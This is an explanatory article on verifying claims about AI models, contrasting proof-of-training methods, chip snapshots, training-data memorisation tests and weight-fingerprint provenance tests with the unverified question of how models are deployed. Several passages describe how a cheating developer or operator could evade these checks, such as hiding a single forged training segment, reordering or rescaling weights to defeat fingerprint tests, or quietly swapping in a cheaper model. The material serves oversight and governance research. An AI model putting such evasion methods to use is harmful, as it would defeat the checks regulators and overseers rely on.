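# Why verifying how an AI model was trained does not verify how it is deployed

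## Training, deployment and what it means to verify a claim

AI verification means checking whether the people who build or use an artificial intelligence system follow a rule, without relying on their word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another follows agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification does not provide certainty, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a checker might settle for being 90 per cent sure.

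Some claims about an AI model concern how it was made, including what data and how much computing went into it and which earlier model it descends from (its provenance). Others concern how people use the finished model, such as which tasks they give it and whether anyone reviews its results. Researchers have developed several ways to check a model's origins, but these mostly do not verify its use, because of how the parts of an AI system fit together.

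### From training run to deployment

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a training run produces. During the run, computers process batches of data, measure how far the model's output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. According to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the largest runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of these adjustments. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. After the run ends, the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

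Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Inference reads the model's weights but doesn't change them, so a model that has answered ten million questions has the same weights it had before the first. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights what those questions were.

The configuration around the weights consists of the operator's instructions to the model, the tools and data sources it can reach, filters on inputs and outputs, sampling settings (which govern how much chance enters the output) and permissions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, lists changes that a provider could make without changing the model's name, such as running the weights at lower numerical precision, reducing the amount of text the model takes into account, substituting a cheaper set of instructions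 or allowing less computation for reasoning. Configuration can also make a model more capable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent when placed in a loop with tools and a lasting memory.

Two lines of notation keep these things apart. Write T for training, d for the data and s for the code and settings of the run. Write F for inference, c for the configuration, x for the input and y for the output. Then

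W = T(d, s)

y = F(W, c, x)

Evidence about a training run is evidence about d, s and the weights W. The configuration c and the input x do not appear in the first line. Operators choose them after training and may change them many times a day.

A deployment decision is an operator's choice of which model to run, in which configuration, for what task and with what authority. Neither formula includes the authority, and both include the task only to the extent that the instructions and inputs reveal it.

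### Two benefits offices

In a hypothetical example, two public offices, A and B, handle applications for housing benefit. Both run the same model with the same weights and configuration. The software passes in an applicant's file, and the model returns "grant" or "refuse" with a short reason. The same rule requires a person to make each final decision in both offices.

In office A, an officer reads every file alongside the model's result and makes the decision, sometimes against the model. In office B, the results collect in a queue and take effect when a clerk confirms the batch. The clerk sees how many cases are in the batch but doesn't have to open any of them. Office A follows the rule, while office B breaks it on any ordinary reading, though its manager could reply that a human confirmed the results.

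A regulator has reason to want the difference checked. Office B saves on salaries, and if nobody can tell the two apart, office A pays to follow the rule while office B gets credit for following it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a level playing field among companies likewise requires evidence good enough that no competitor can gain by breaking the rules in secret. States face a sharper form of the problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties forgo a deal they both want because neither can trust the other to keep it. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

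### A Prover who cheats only in secret

The literature borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover claims to follow a rule and supplies evidence; the Verifier checks the claim without trusting the Prover. A government may verify a company, or two states may each take both roles at once. In the example, each office is a Prover, and the ministry that supervises them is the Verifier. The firm that trained the model is a separate party. Ansari stresses that the developer, the deployer who runs inference and the user who sends queries are generally different parties, so a developer could document its training run in full without knowing how office B arranges its queue.

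How hard the Verifier's job is depends on the kind of opponent it expects. Work on secure protocols has traditionally assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than intended, or a malicious one, who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell thought that business, politics and diplomacy called for something in between, because companies and governments will cheat but fear the embarrassment of exposure. Their covert adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, but weighs the gain against the risk of being caught. Shavit applied the idea to AI by assuming that the Prover may profit from breaking a training rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant.

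Aumann and Lindell measure that risk with a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party sends two sealed copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it. Tampering with one copy is therefore detected half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10. The protocol guarantees only this minimum risk of detection, so cheating can still succeed.

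The detection probability ε needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose an office gains g if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if the ministry finds out. On average, the office benefits from cheating only when (1 − ε)g is greater than εL, that is, when ε is below g/(g + L). If L is nine times g, a one-in-ten chance of detection reduces the expected gain to zero. Verifiers can therefore check a random sample instead of everything.

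Sampling records helps only where honest and dishonest conduct leave different evidence. If offices A and B hand over identical records, the ministry has no chance of detecting the dishonest one, however many records it checks.

### Correct records and complete records

Verification of this kind usually starts with the Prover declaring what it did, and the Verifier then tests that declaration. Baker and colleagues want declarations to be both correct and complete. A record is correct if the computation it describes took place as stated, and the whole set of records is complete if it covers everything the Prover did.

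Nuclear inspections show how much these demands can differ. For about two decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated in practice on material that states had declared, at declared sites. In 1991 it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that its checks on declared material had not been designed to find. The agency's member states then insisted that it look for undeclared activity too.

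Baker and colleagues started from the agency's framework and divided the work for AI along similar lines. For declared uses of computing power, the Verifier must establish that the Prover did the training or inference it claims, and then that this work satisfies the rule, since a Prover can honestly declare a violation. For undeclared uses, the Verifier must rule out unlogged work on known machines and any work on unreported machines.

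A Verifier can test correctness one record at a time. To test completeness, it needs a total from a source other than the Prover, because the records it has can't show whether others are missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes getting this total from a data centre's traffic. The Verifier captures all data going in and out, timestamps it and computes a hash of it, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the data. The Prover later has to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The Prover can also publish a hash of a record to fix its contents in advance without revealing them, which cryptographers call a commitment.

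Office B's log of model runs might be accurate and complete, and the office would still break the rule, because the rule is about what the clerk does. Baker and colleagues confine their main analysis to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. It is far from obvious that "a person must make each final decision" can be restated in those terms.

### Six questions about a deployment

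Saying that a deployment "has been verified" can leave unclear what the checker found. Verification can involve six separate questions, and answering one seldom settles another.

1. Which weights ran? The offices pay for a particular model, but a supplier under heavy load could quietly run a smaller one. *FlashProve-Next* rates such swaps as undetectable from the visible text alone when they are infrequent.
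2. Did those weights produce the output on record? The supplier might have returned a stored answer to a similar earlier request, or an employee might have edited the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) treats this as a claim of the form f(x) = y, which a Verifier can check by running the computation again.
3. In which configuration did they run? One added line of instructions, such as "refuse in doubtful cases", could change hundreds of outcomes while the weights stay the same.
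4. Has the operator declared every use? An office might log its housing cases faithfully and run the same model on disability claims without logging anything.
5. For what purpose did the operator run the model? A score for how likely an application is to contain errors can help staff decide whom to assist with the form, or whom to investigate for fraud. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes a coarse version of this question among the things that could be verified, namely whether someone used a system in a particular industry such as healthcare, finance or the military.
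6. Who had the final say? In office A it was the officer. In office B a clerk confirmed the batch, and the model's result stood in every case.

In the example, the two offices have the same answer to every question except who had the final say. A Verifier who settled the other five questions beyond doubt still could not tell A from B.

### Why proposals began with training

Most of the early work concentrated on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods, all aimed at unauthorised training runs or unauthorised data centres. This focus made practical sense because, as Ansari describes the period, a few large laboratories carried out a few very long computations, which determined what the best models could do. These computations needed large numbers of specialised chips, which leave what Shavit calls a large physical and logistical footprint,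 and the organisations that owned such chips were generally big enough to cope with regulation. The supply chain is also narrow, with TSMC alone manufacturing roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

Inference has few of the features that make training easier to verify. It runs continuously, in small amounts, for many customers at once. Scher and Thiergart consider it critical to many policy goals but difficult to monitor, since inspectors would have to know about all of it. They acknowledge that their own focus on training compute is a stand-in. They write that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous deployment as well as dangerous development, but that the field did not yet understand AI safety well enough to analyse such a goal properly.

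Legal thresholds took the same shape. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither threshold attaches a duty to inference, as Ansari observes. (The observation concerns the thresholds; it does not mean that those instruments ignore deployment altogether.)

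A threshold of this kind can work only as well as the method used to check developers' reports about their training runs. Shavit proposed checking these reports with a variant of proof-of-learning, in which the Verifier repeats selected parts of a recorded training run to see whether they produce the claimed weights.

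## Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

Proof-of-learning began as a way to settle who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses two situations. A thief might copy a trained model and claim to have made it, or a company might hand parts of a training run to outside computers and want to know that they did the work. An honest trainer has a record of how the weights changed from their starting values to their final ones, which a thief or a shirker lacks. Jia and colleagues designed the method only for training because inference takes much less computation and methods for checking it already existed.

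### What the Prover records

One batch of data and the adjustment that follows it make up a step, and a full pass through the data is an epoch. During the run the Prover keeps:

- a checkpoint every k steps;
- a list of the data points in each batch, in order of use;
- a hash of each batch;
- the settings, such as the shape of the network and the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment.

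Checkpoints take up most of the space in a training transcript, since saving the weights every k steps in a run of T steps produces about T/k full copies. Developers commonly save one copy per epoch anyway to resume after an interruption, so the extra storage can be small.

The Prover encrypts the record so that only the Verifier can read it, then signs, dates and publishes it. A thief who later copies the record cannot show an earlier date. The Prover can keep private data until the Verifier asks for it, but without hashes of that data in the record, a cheating Prover could later invent data to fit its checkpoints.

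### How the Verifier repeats a segment

The Verifier first examines the starting weights. Many runs start from random weights drawn from a known distribution, and a standard statistical test checks whether each layer's weights fit it. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps accurately and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, one network failed the test after seven training steps on average and another after a single step, when both were still little more accurate than guessing. A run that starts from an existing model needs a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start.

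The Verifier then chooses pairs of checkpoints k steps apart. For each pair it loads the earlier checkpoint, W_t, confirms that the data match the recorded hashes and runs the recorded batches through the same k steps. The result is the Verifier's own version of the later checkpoint, W′_{t+k}. The segment passes if

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance that the Verifier sets beforehand.

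Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so the Verifier repeats only some. Jia and colleagues select the Q largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each epoch. This rule is good at catching a forgery that takes little computation, in which a thief trains a fresh model briefly from a random start, trains the stolen model for a few more steps, and joins the two records. The jump between them is the only false part of the combined record. With 390 steps per epoch, repeating one randomly chosen step per epoch would find that jump with a probability of only 1 in 390. But the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so checking the largest change in each epoch was enough to expose it.

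A Prover who knows Q can get around the rule by making Q genuine changes in every epoch that are larger than the false one, so the false one goes unchecked. Jia and colleagues suggested also repeating some segments chosen at random.

They also considered a thief who works backwards from the stolen weights to a plausible starting point. Each backward step takes at least as much computation as a training step, and in their tests the reconstructed starting weights failed the statistical test. They conjectured that this would always be so but had no proof.

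### Why the check needs a tolerance

Two runs with identical data, settings and starting weights still drift apart. Jia and colleagues write a training step as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η·g_t + z_t

where η is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and z_t is a small random disturbance from the chips and their low-level software. Each step starts from the slightly disturbed result of the one before, so the differences accumulate. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the uncertainty about the path grows in proportion to the number of steps.

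Jia and colleagues measured the drift on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Both datasets are standard collections with 50,000 small training pictures each, and each model trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They used a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models of the same design that start from different weights and train separately on the same data. For ResNet-20, the largest errors on that scale were as follows.

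| What the Verifier repeats | Distance from the recorded weights |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software settings that limit randomness | 0.569 |

Repeating an entire honest run thus produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The settings that limit randomness slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they brought no such improvement for ResNet-50. Repeating short segments worked better. With checkpoints about one epoch apart, the error for ResNet-20 stayed below even the 0.569 in the third row, without slowing training or lowering accuracy.

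The Verifier can therefore set δ above the error that an honest Prover would produce and well below 1. The right value depends on the chips, network, data and segment length, so someone has to calibrate it for each kind of run. Any tampering that moves the weights by less than δ will pass.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that a run has 100 segments and that 10 of them are false, meaning that the recorded data and settings would not produce the recorded weights. The Verifier picks 5 segments at random, and any false one fails when repeated. The chance of picking only honest segments is

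(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

so the Verifier finds at least one false segment with a probability of about 42 per cent. Repeating 20 segments raises this to about 90 per cent. The picture is much worse if the Prover needs only one false segment.

| Segments repeated | Chance of detection if 10 are false | Chance of detection if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 5% |
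| 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 50% |

These percentages correspond to Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor. With 5 repeats and 10 false segments, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 1.4 times the gain. With only one false segment, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. Random sampling is therefore a good defence against a Prover that cheats throughout a run, but a poor one if the Prover can get what it wants from a single short stretch.

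The calculation also assumes that the Prover cannot change its records after it learns which segments the Verifier has picked. Two recent proposals use commitments to ensure this. In *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking the training behind scientific results, the scientist hashes each epoch's checkpoints and publishes the combined hash on a shared ledger. Segments are then drawn using a random number that did not exist before the hash was published, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The scientist can delete every segment that was not drawn, and so never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits once, after training, and keeps the saved states. The trainer later reveals the states at either end of each sampled interval, and the hashes show whether they have changed since the commitment.

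### Shavit's harder problem

Jia and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it passes the check and takes fewer resources than honest training. Other researchers have since found such forgeries. Nobody had proved an efficient scheme secure when Shavit took up the method in 2023.

Shavit wanted to use proof-of-learning against an opponent better equipped than a model thief. A thief has the final weights and perhaps the data, but no record of how training produced the weights. A developer hiding a forbidden training run has the true record and can use it to construct a false one. Shavit supposes that a developer might pay double the price of a run to break a rule unnoticed, so even an expensive forgery could be worthwhile. The Verifier therefore needs proof that a transcript is the original one, or very close to it, which Shavit calls proof-of-training-transcript.

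A protocol is J-efficient if the Verifier can finish its checks within time J. It is F-hard if no forger working for less than time F can produce a substantially different transcript that is likely to pass. A good protocol would have a small J and an F so large that forgery becomes impractical. Shavit left finding such a protocol as an open problem.

#### Snapshots on the chips

The Verifier also needs evidence that a run took place at all, which Shavit proposed collecting from the chips. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a run holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy the slice to the Prover's storage and record a hash of it. The hash would stay in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random,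 or the Prover could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Snapshots also have to be infrequent, because the other chips in the run may have to wait during each one. Shavit's example calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days.

One slice reveals little by itself, but it is very hard to explain with a false transcript. The Prover must produce a transcript that leads to the slice on record. Even if every weight is rounded to a single bit, far more than 2^1,000,000 slices are possible, and the data and settings of the run determine almost exactly which one appears. Inspectors would use a register of chip owners to find out which chips exist, and would visit a random sample of them to read the hashes and look for physical tampering.

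Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium, with one to five years of work remaining. One difficulty is that the same chips also run jobs such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Until there is one, some chips must go without the logging firmware, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. The transcripts may therefore be correct even though the set is incomplete.

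#### Closing off easy lies

A Prover could falsely claim that a snapshot contains only random starting weights. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short number, called a seed, using a public formula, so that the Verifier can regenerate them.

The Prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training begins. It would not yet know what the weights will be when a snapshot is taken, so it could not prepare a false history that ends at those weights. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, so much of the data does not exist in advance. The Verifier also has an advantage because the Prover must hand in its transcript without knowing which tests will follow.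 Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps some of its detection methods secret.

#### Repeating a secret run

Transcripts contain the Prover's most valuable secrets, including its data and weights. To protect them, Shavit proposes using a small trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides accept, with no outside connection or permanent storage.

1. The Prover reports the snapshot hashes from its chips, together with hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints that explain them.
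2. The Verifier chooses which chips to inspect and which segments to repeat.
3. The Prover loads the actual files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the chosen segments and compares the results with the snapshots, within a tolerance.
5. The cluster reports a pass or a failure, and the files never leave it.

Scher and Thiergart think partial repetition of this kind can establish almost every property of a training run, provided the two sides share the expense and have a data centre they both trust. Shavit expects the overhead of saving checkpoints, storing transcripts and repeating segments to grow in proportion to the Prover's total compute. Developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead far more readily than a 20 per cent one.

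### What the framework can check and what it leaves out

Once a transcript has passed, the trusted cluster can test it against the rules. Shavit lists several properties that a Verifier could determine:

- the total computing power used in training;
- the contents of the data, such as whether a language model learned from code for breaking into computers;
- the settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning;
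- the finished model's scores on benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability.

A rule can combine these. For example, it might forbid a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on programming tasks from scoring above a set limit on a particular test.

Benchmark scores are the Verifier's best evidence of how the model will behave in use. But they measure the weights only in the configuration that the inspectors chose for the test, and an operator can later add tools or instructions that the inspectors never tried.

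Shavit says the framework does not cover small training runs, although small models and modified copies of large ones can also do serious harm. It also does not stop a finished model from spreading. Once the weights exist, people can copy them without detection and run them on ordinary consumer graphics chips, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. Shavit calls preventing this spread a major challenge in its own right and leaves it to others.

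Shavit also leaves the misuse of trained models out of scope, for ethical as well as technical reasons. Exhaustive enforcement through hardware would require monitoring what citizens do on their own computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable. The framework therefore focuses on whether and how the most dangerous models are created. Shavit suggests that a government could approve a training run on condition that the developer is willing to follow later rules on use, but repeating the run cannot establish whether the developer will follow them. In the housing example, the firm that trained the model could pass all of these tests, and the ministry would have the same transcript for offices A and B.

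### Testing what a model remembers

Repeating training takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which segments to repeat. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for signs that a developer had lied about its data that take less compute to check. They call the general problem proof-of-training-data. The Verifier has to detect, without repeating the whole run, that the Prover trained on a different dataset from the one it claims.

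Their main test relies on a habit of language models. Just after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well, and the advantage then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A positive value means that the model does better on d than on comparable texts it has not seen. If the transcript is honest, memorisation of the data in a segment should jump between the checkpoint before that segment and the checkpoint after it. The Verifier can look for the jump in a small sample of the texts, and it only needs to run the model, which is cheaper than training it.

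Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of models whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. On average, memorisation of each segment of training data peaked at the checkpoint directly after that segment. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

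#### Data that the Prover left out

The same measurements give a rough upper limit on how much of the declared data the Prover secretly skipped. The calculation uses a cut-off for the jump in memorisation, set so that 10 per cent of unseen texts fall below it. In an honest segment, perhaps only 1 per cent of texts would fall below it. If the Prover skipped half of the segment, that half would behave like unseen text, and about 5.5 per cent of the declared texts would fall below the cut-off. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives an upper limit of about 55 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent actually skipped.

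Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 after leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data in a segment. Using a 1 per cent sample of the texts, they could consistently tell complete segments from those missing only 5 per cent of their data. A high ceiling does not prove that anything is missing, so the Verifier would use it to decide which segments to repeat.

#### Data that the Prover added

Secret additions to the training data are harder to detect, because the Verifier cannot test for texts it has never seen. Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent of computer code to single segments of a GPT-2 run. The memorisation test missed the additions, but they caused unusually large changes in the weights. Repeating the training for the suspicious segments confirmed that the declared data could not have produced those changes.

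The smallest change Choi and colleagues tested, in either direction, was 5 per cent. That is only roughly 0.3 per cent of all the training data, but it amounts to about 25 million tokens. Enforcing a rule against training on a particular manual or a few hundred dangerous documents would require a far more sensitive test. They say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers for forbidden behaviour). It would also miss a modest amount of extra data in a handful of segments, the weakness shown in the right-hand column of the sampling table.

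#### Tying the run to the data

Another part of their method makes it harder to construct a second dataset that leads to the same weights. The Prover hashes its whole dataset together with a number it chooses, then uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset would change both. A forger therefore can't design texts to push the weights in a desired direction, because it doesn't know where in the run each text will fall.

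The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments that are repeated. Like Shavit's proposal, they don't apply to reinforcement learning, and they require the Verifier to have hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the Verifier may see the Prover's data and weights and will keep them secret. They presented the whole set of tests as an initial proposal, without a proof of security.

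### Proofs of training in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has reduced the computation needed to check training by repeating it, and has begun to supply security proofs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that writes a signed entry for every training step. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short summaries of the weights and of the training software's internal state, before and after the step. The entries form a chain, so nobody can remove or alter one without breaking the links. The system also repeats a random selection of steps during training, about 1 per cent of them in the experiments.

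Where Shavit had inspectors in mind, Liu and Sharma want scientists to be able to trust one another's results without repeating expensive experiments. The trainer therefore does the heavy computation, and a reader with far less computing power can check the finished certificate.

The main technical idea is to summarise the weights by projecting them onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. A cheat could try to change the weights without changing the projections, but Liu and Sharma prove that such a change almost certainly has to alter many weights at once. Repeating randomly selected steps is then likely to catch a run with many false ones. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of selection, a run with 300 false steps escapes detection with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

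Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. In the tests on several chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at levels other researchers consider sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi and colleagues' statistical test was much worse at detecting additions in the same tests. When Liu and Sharma deliberately altered a model while trying to preserve its summary, the system detected every alteration that meaningfully changed the model's outputs.

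Their proof of security changes the position that Shavit described in 2023. It puts an upper limit on the chance that a run with a given number of false steps will pass, but it assumes that the trainer cannot break standard cryptography and that a cryptographically secure mechanism protects the program that writes the entries. The fast version they tested protects this program by scrambling its code instead, and they simply assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify the program. That may be reasonable among scientists competing for a place on a leaderboard, but Shavit had in mind a much more dangerous opponent, a state with skilled hackers and full control of the machines.

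Cryptographers have pursued the more ambitious aim of verifying training without repeating any steps. A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover demonstrate that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs, and the Verifier can check the proof with much less computation than the original required. Shavit rejected such proofs in 2023 because they could not handle long training runs on models with billions of weights. Liu and Sharma still consider them too slow in most cases. They cite a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. A large run can have a million steps and a model many times that size. Not everyone agrees. Liu and Sharma's own references include a 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

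For now, the practical method is to repeat samples of the training run. *SciCheck* combines this with statistical tests, as Choi and colleagues did, because statistics alone cannot show that anyone carried out the run. Liu and Sharma describe their system as ready for academic models and models with published weights, but it covers only training. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can recompute the summary and match it to the last entry in the chain, but a customer who uses the model only through a company's online service cannot do this because they don't have the weights.

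## Weight fingerprints and tests of model provenance

Proofs of training depend on records that the trainer kept. Many models come without such records, or with a claim about their origin that someone has reason to doubt. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a start-up that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new data) and, to get around the licence, claims to have built it from scratch. Provenance tests are meant to settle such disputes by examining the finished model.

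### Four ways to recognise a model

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" loosely, and it helps to separate four things.

A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. If two weight files have different hashes, they could be completely different models or the same model with one number altered.

A planted fingerprint is a secret response that the developer trains into the model before release. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Xu and colleagues in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. The developer can later give a suspect model the start of the string and see whether it produces the rest. This test works through an online service, but only for models fingerprinted in advance. Nikolić and colleagues add that planting a fingerprint may make the model worse, and that ordinary customisation can remove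 it.

A natural fingerprint needs no preparation. Every model keeps traces of its random initial weights, and models derived from it keep them too. Reading these traces usually requires a copy of the weights.

The fourth kind comes from outputs alone. The tester sends the same questions to several models and compares the answers. This also works through an online service, but anything else that affects the answers, such as the operator's instructions, can interfere with the comparison.

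### Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Their test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned to imitate the other's outputs (distillation).

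The test relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which hold intermediate results, and their order has no meaning. Swapping two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. Random starting weights favour no particular order and standard training methods treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce any reordered copy as the original. The tester can therefore create alternative versions of a model without training anything:

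1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on.
2. Reorder the first model's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this T times.
3. Count the number of reordered copies, m, that are at least as similar to the second model as the original was.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + m)/(T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order of the units matches no better than any other. If one model descends from the other, their units still line up, and reordering them destroys the match. With 99 reordered copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models the pairing is random, so a standard formula gives the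 p-value without any reordered copies.

The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 published models of the same design. When Meta's Llama 2 was compared with four unrelated models, the faster tests gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. For four models descended from Llama 2, the p-values were too small for the software to represent. One of these, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the largest Llama 2 model.

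The p-value protects against false accusations whatever the owner of the second model has done to it, but the owner can still evade the test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change any output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which relies on the fact that in many language models two sets of weights feed the same hidden units. Anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged. The test pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree.

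The researchers could not prove that this second test gives exact p-values. But across 141 unrelated pairs of models, its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and they were almost zero for every related pair. The test still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. It could also identify which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

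Neither test shows which model descends from the other. Both give the same result for a parent and its child as for two models fine-tuned separately from a common ancestor. The definition of independence also does not account for distillation, so a Verifier enforcing a rule against training on another model's outputs would need different evidence.

### Measuring how closely models are related

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, try to grade relationships. They distinguish models of independent origin, models from the same series but of different sizes, and models that share a base, meaning that they started from the same trained weights. Their main measure, Trace, begins with the size of each weight matrix (a table of weights within a layer):

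t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The singular values σ₁ to σₙ measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along each of its main directions. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared weights, so t(W) is quick to compute.

Each layer contains several kinds of matrix. For each kind, Chen and colleagues list the sizes from the first layer to the last to form a profile. They correlate the two models' profiles, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers, and average the correlations over all kinds. An average near 1 means that the sizes rise and fall together in the two models.

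| Relationship | Trace score |
|---|---|
| Independent origin | 0.311 on average |
| Same series, different size | 0.650 on average, 0.930 at most |
| Shared base | 0.997 at least |

The gap above 0.930 separates shared-base models cleanly from the rest. The boundary between the first two rows is much less reliable. When Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights, the same-series score for two Gemma models fell from 0.617 to 0.029, and the scores for two other pairs out of ten also dropped sharply, although the paper describes the same-series scores as stable. The noise barely affected the shared-base scores, which matter most in a licence dispute.

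Noise aside, an owner could deliberately disguise a model's weights. In many models, they could multiply one matrix by some factor and divide a later one by the same factor without changing the outputs. Using a different factor in each layer would distort the profile that Trace measures.

Trace cannot distinguish between models that share a base, because they all score close to 1. To compare these models, Chen and colleagues measure how far the main directions of the matrices have rotated. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the alignment score was 0.976 with 5,200 examples and 0.889 with 52,000, while Trace stayed at 0.998 or above. A low alignment score suggests that the weights have moved far from the parent's, but it doesn't show what the model learned.

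### When only the outputs are available

Simply comparing outputs is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, differed from its parent in its word predictions more than some unrelated models did. Nikolić and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a suspect resembles its supposed parent more than it resembles a set of control models. Their test has five steps:

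1. Draw up a few thousand short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Give every prompt to the suspect, the possible parents and the controls, and record only the first token of each answer.
3. For each possible parent and each control, work out the share of prompts on which it gave the same token as the suspect.
4. Find the model with the highest share. If it is a control, report that no parent has turned up.
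5. Otherwise, test whether its lead over every other model is too large to be chance, with thresholds that keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5 per cent.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with one possible parent on 40 per cent of prompts and with the best control on 30 per cent. That difference could easily be luck over 30 prompts, but not over 3,000.

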